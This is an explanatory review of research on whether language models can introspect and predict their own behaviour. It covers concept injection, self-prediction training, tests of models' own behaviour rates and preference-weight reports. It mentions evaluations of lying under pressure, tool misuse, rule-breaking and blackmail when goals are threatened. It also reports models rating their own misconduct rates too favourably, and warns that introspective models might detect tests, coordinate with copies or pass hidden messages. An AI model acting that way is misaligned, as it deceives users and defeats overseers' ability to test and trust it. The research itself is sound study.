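Accurate reports aren't enough to show that a model has such second-order representations. A simple rule could output "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside the network passed a threshold, and it might be right every time without representing anything about the network's states. Singh and colleagues would be more convinced if a model's representation of "my processing is abnormal" responded to many kinds of abnormality and the model used it for other purposes, such as deciding when to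 express doubt.

By this standard, the behavior-change experiment is evidence for privileged access but not for introspection in the strong sense. If the model had stored a separate description of itself, that description might well have gone out of date when the model changed. Predictions that update automatically look more like the result of the model rerunning its original computation. Singh and colleagues don't claim to refute Binder and colleagues, whose definition of introspection doesn't require second-order representations.

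Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He would call Binder and colleagues' results self-modeling or self-simulation and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states. Their study asks about a model's behavior, not its current state. Lindsey requires that a self-report be accurate, that it causally depend on the state it describes, that this dependence not run through the model's own written output, and that the report draw on an internal representation of the state. He acknowledges that his experiments don't directly demonstrate the last requirement.

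Lindsey's own method, concept injection, directly alters a model's internal activity and tests whether the model notices. He recorded the activity that text in capital letters produces, subtracted the activity from a control prompt, and added the difference to Claude Opus 4.1 while asking whether it detected an injected thought. The model reported one and linked it to loudness or shouting. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified injected concepts about 20% of the time, and Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* said the experiment showed that models can detect injections "at least sometimes", but researchers still disagree about what the models are detecting. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the model's activity alone and told it in the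 prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these as injections too, and they could not reliably tell the two apart even when "the text was manipulated" was one of the possible answers. They may have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues also cite a study in which a model fine-tuned for the task detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. They point out that such training may create a new, specialized mechanism instead of revealing a general ability to introspect.

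## Does self-prediction training make other self-reports trustworthy?

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the second character of an output has no practical use. They studied it partly because Perez and Long propose training models on checkable questions about themselves, in the hope that the accuracy carries over to uncheckable ones, such as whether the models are conscious or suffering. The plan is attractive because scientists already rely on self-reports to study consciousness in people. In a survey that Perez and Long cite, consciousness researchers' four favorite measures of conscious perception all involved self-report.

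Perez and Long's proposed training questions cover a model's abilities ("Do you know the answer to question Q?") and its internal processes ("Which text in the input most influenced your answer to question Q?"). Researchers would leave whole categories of question out of the training and test the model on those. If a model learned to apply the concept of uncertainty to itself, and then correctly applied other concepts without training on them, it might also apply "desire" or "pain" to itself correctly. Their table of these steps has a question mark for "desire". Perez and Long add that self-reports are unlikely to generalize to consciousness if they don't generalize across very different kinds of checkable question.

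### How far the skill spread in the original study

Even on the kinds of question used in training, accuracy fell quickly when models had to predict later parts of their output:

| Part of the output | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Llama 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First character | 58.4% | 62.1% | 63.7% | 41.9% |
| Second character | 49.3% | 57.6% | 47.7% | 32.4% |
| Third character | 38.7% | 48.4% | 30.0% | 23.6% |
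| First word | 61.6% | 41.6% | 67.3% | 45.6% |
| Second word | 15.1% | 13.5% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| Third word | 8.6% | 8.0% | 6.1% | 3.1% |

Binder and colleagues suspect that the same difficulty explains why most models could not predict a story's main character or the length of their own response. Both depend on much more of the output than its first word.

Binder and colleagues used the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, to check whether self-prediction training transfers to other kinds of self-knowledge. Because any fine-tuning on similar tasks might raise scores, they also fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4o as a control. Its training tasks closely resembled self-prediction but came with worked examples in the prompt, so it could learn them without introspecting. The self-prediction model scored 0.48, the control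 0.49 and the original GPT-4o 0.47.

The self-prediction model did much better on one part of the dataset, where a model predicts the tokens (words or word fragments) it writes. It scored 0.41, while the control and the original model each scored 0.26. But this task is almost the same as the one it was trained on.

Three yes-or-no tests came closer to what a user might want to know. The model had to say whether an opinion in the prompt had swayed its answer, whether it would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?", and whether its answer was correct. All three versions of GPT-4o scored between 47% and 55%, which is about chance. The "Are you sure?" result is especially discouraging because that test, like the self-prediction training, required the model to predict its own behavior in a hypothetical situation.

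### Predicting behavior across many situations

Developers usually care more about how a model tends to behave across many situations than about its output for one prompt. Between June and August 2026, Blandfort and Urja Pawar tested how well models know their own general tendencies, using twelve model entries. Six were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

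Their nine evaluations measured:

- accuracy on exam questions
- giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees
- choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
- demographic bias in decisions such as loans
- misusing tools under pressure
- lying under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules while acting as its customer-service agent
- handing airline customers over to a human
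- blackmail, leaking and similar actions when the model's goals are under threat

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the one that tests whether a model gives up correct answers, the conditions are exam subjects, and the researchers measured how often the model gave in on each subject. They then asked the model to predict those rates and calculated how well its predictions correlated with the real ones. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in 0% of the time on every subject, so its predictions didn't indicate where it would give in most often.

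The researchers varied whom the question was about and how much the model saw:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, seeing the exact items | 0.28 |
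| Other models on themselves, seeing the exact items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so asking about the model itself had no clear effect. Each model's item-based predictions fit its own behavior at 0.27 and other models' behavior at 0.25.

We can learn little from a low score when models all behave alike. Only about 4% of the measurable variation in exam accuracy was specific to a model, so self-knowledge could add almost nothing. For breaking the airline's rules, about 97% of the measurable variation was model-specific, but the models saw only the start of a long interaction and may have struggled to predict the rest. Item-based self-predictions added a little information beyond the average behavior of other models (a partial correlation of 0.12), but Blandfort notes that this could come from reading the test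 items well instead of from self-knowledge.

The one clear effect of asking about "you" was that models predicted more favorable rates. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for a generic agent, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. They also predicted higher exam accuracy for themselves. Some of this difference may come from how models interpret the question. When asked what they would do, they often stated a policy, such as "I would not", and gave a rate of exactly zero, whereas they more often estimated a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. Either way, a model's assurance that it would not do something harmful is weak evidence that it wouldn't.

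Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves. Their correlation was 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so the study can't rule out a modest improvement.

### Repeating the training

None of those models had any self-prediction training. Blandfort therefore repeated Binder and colleagues' training on four open models, using 30,000 examples of each model's own behavior. The table shows accuracy on single prompts from new categories, followed by the two kinds of self-prediction from the larger study:

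| Model | Single-prompt accuracy | Correlation, from a description | Correlation, seeing the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

A second table in the study gives slightly different item-based results for Gemma (from 0.12 to 0.14) and DeepSeek (from 0.40 to 0.27). In both tables, single-prompt prediction improved a great deal, but the other kinds of self-prediction showed no consistent gain. On the tool-misuse evaluation, the models' self-descriptions were as uninformative after training as before.

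This replicates only part of the original result. Blandfort confirms that training improves self-prediction but reports no cross-prediction results for these models, so we can't tell whether another model trained on the same examples would have done worse.

The lack of transfer to the item-based questions is surprising because, like the hypothetical questions used in training, they show the model an exact prompt and ask about its response. The main difference is that the item-based questions require the model to state how often it would respond in a certain way. In Binder and colleagues' calibration test, trained models' predictions did reflect such frequencies, but the researchers calculated the frequencies from repeated samples, so the models never had to state them.

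The researchers also trained models to predict rates by showing them several questions of one type and asking how many out of 100 such questions they would answer "yes". All four models got much better at predicting their tendency to say "yes" on new categories of question. The training also transferred somewhat to the demographic-bias evaluation, even after the researchers adjusted for the models having become more typical and so easier to predict. The same adjustment eliminated Llama's gain on that evaluation from single-prompt training. But rate training did not consistently improve the models' predictions of their exam accuracy or of how often they would give up correct answers, and it changed the behavior that the models were learning to describe.

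Blandfort offers a possible explanation. While a model processes a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about the response it is about to give, and fine-tuning only has to connect that information to the answer. But a single forward pass may not represent how often the model does something across hundreds of situations. Training could then teach the model only to associate a type of question with a number, which would not carry over to other types. The researchers call this an interpretation and suggest testing it by looking for a model's behavior rates in its internal activity.

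### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) had more success with a different kind of self-report in *Self-Interpretability*. They asked models how much each feature of an option counts in their decisions.

They invented 100 characters who each make one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, including size and ceiling height. A character picks the option with the higher score:

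score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each x is the option's normalized value on one attribute, and each w is the weight the character gives that attribute. The researchers drew the weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character without showing the models the weights. They then had the models make new choices, estimated from these the weights the models were using, and asked the models in separate conversations to report those weights.

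The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about condos doesn't explain the result.

Next, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. Finally, they trained the models on correct reports for all 100 characters and tested them on 100 new characters with new types of decision. The models had not been trained to have particular preferences for these characters, so they relied on their existing ideas, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like.

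| Preferences reported | GPT-4o, before → after | GPT-4o mini, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Learned through fine-tuning | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.75 |
| Existing ideas about new characters | 0.46 → 0.71 | 0.40 → 0.70 |

The first row is better evidence of self-knowledge than the second. The learned preferences were random, but the models' existing ideas about Jean Valjean's cereal presumably resemble what other models and people would guess. A model could report those weights fairly well from common sense, and training might have helped mainly by teaching it to express preferences on this scale. The experiment compared each model only with itself before training. Useful controls would be to have another model guess the same weights, or to ask about AI models in general, as Blandfort did.

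Even the first row may not involve introspection. Plunkett and colleagues point out that learning to choose low ceilings might also have taught the models to describe Macbeth as someone who likes low ceilings, without the models examining how they decide. The researchers also did not test whether the training helps with anything other than weighing attributes.

Still, the study shows that models can report more than their next output. A weight describes a pattern across many choices, and single-prompt training did not help Blandfort's models describe such patterns. But a weight also affects each individual choice, so it may be present in a model's internal activity in a way that an overall rate of misconduct is not.

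### From self-prediction to sentience

Even perfect self-prediction would not show that a model's other self-reports are true. Suppose a researcher asks a model how it would answer "Are you conscious?" The model predicts "no", and in a separate conversation it does answer "no". The prediction is correct whether or not the model is conscious, because the researcher checks it only against the model's answer. If the developer then trained the model to answer "yes", its prediction should change to "yes" as well, just as predictions followed behavior in Binder and colleagues' second experiment.

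Self-prediction is only one of many kinds of question that Perez and Long propose for training, so its failure to transfer does not refute their plan. A model trained on many kinds, including questions about its internal processes, might generalize better. But the results so far make it less likely that any single kind of training will be enough.

The plan also has to deal with answers that come from ordinary training. Developers can reward a model for denying that it is conscious, and users of a romantic chatbot may reward it for claiming feelings. Perez and Long suggest removing text about consciousness from the training data, or labeling it so the model can learn to ignore it. They admit that removing the text could leave a model unable to discuss the subject. They also suggest neither rewarding nor penalizing claims about consciousness.

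To find out whether introspection affects the answer, they would train two versions of a model. One would learn to answer questions about itself, such as "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?" The control would learn similar questions that don't require introspection, such as "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" Researchers would then compare how likely each version is to report a state such as pain:

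ratio = chance that the trained version reports the state / chance that the control reports it

If the trained version said it felt pain 30% of the time and the control 10%, the ratio would be 3. Perez and Long interpret a ratio above 1 as introspective evidence for the state. But the ratio measures only how much the training changed the answer. We can conclude that the change made the answer more accurate only if we already believe that the training transfers to questions about pain.

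Their other checks include whether a model's answers stay the same when the wording changes and whether similar models agree. Blandfort's results suggest that these are weak tests. The models' self-descriptions were very stable across repeated questions and similar across models, but they contained little information specific to each model. Models could likewise agree about consciousness because they learned from similar text.

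A stronger check would look for an internal state that plausibly corresponds to the report and helps cause it. For reports of suffering, Perez and Long give the example of a drop in predicted reward. They acknowledge that we can't say precisely what to look for, because current theories of consciousness are too vague and disputed. Self-reports also can't persuade someone who believes only living things can be conscious.

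Binder and colleagues accept that trusting a model's statements about its internal states may seem far-fetched, but they point out that people have come to trust models more on factual questions as models have grown larger and been better trained for truthfulness. Since simple fine-tuning was enough to produce the self-prediction they observed, they think further scaling and more targeted training could make introspection useful for investigating moral status. Plunkett and colleagues' results give this some support, because targeted training did make reports more accurate. But developers could improve factual answers by checking them against known facts, which nobody can do for reports about sentience. Binder and colleagues recognize that progress would depend on models generalizing from questions that are easy to verify to ones that are hard to verify. None of the training experiments described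 in this section tested reports about consciousness or suffering.

Training could also change the state that researchers want to measure. On some theories, consciousness consists partly in a system representing its own internal states, so teaching a model to introspect might make it conscious. If the trained model then reports being conscious, the report might be true only of the trained version. Perez and Long argue that a denial would still be informative about the original model, because in that case the training could only have made consciousness more likely.

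Perez and Long warn that such training could therefore create, alter or destroy states that matter morally. Binder and colleagues warn that more introspective models might work out how developers test them, coordinate with their own copies or exchange hidden messages.
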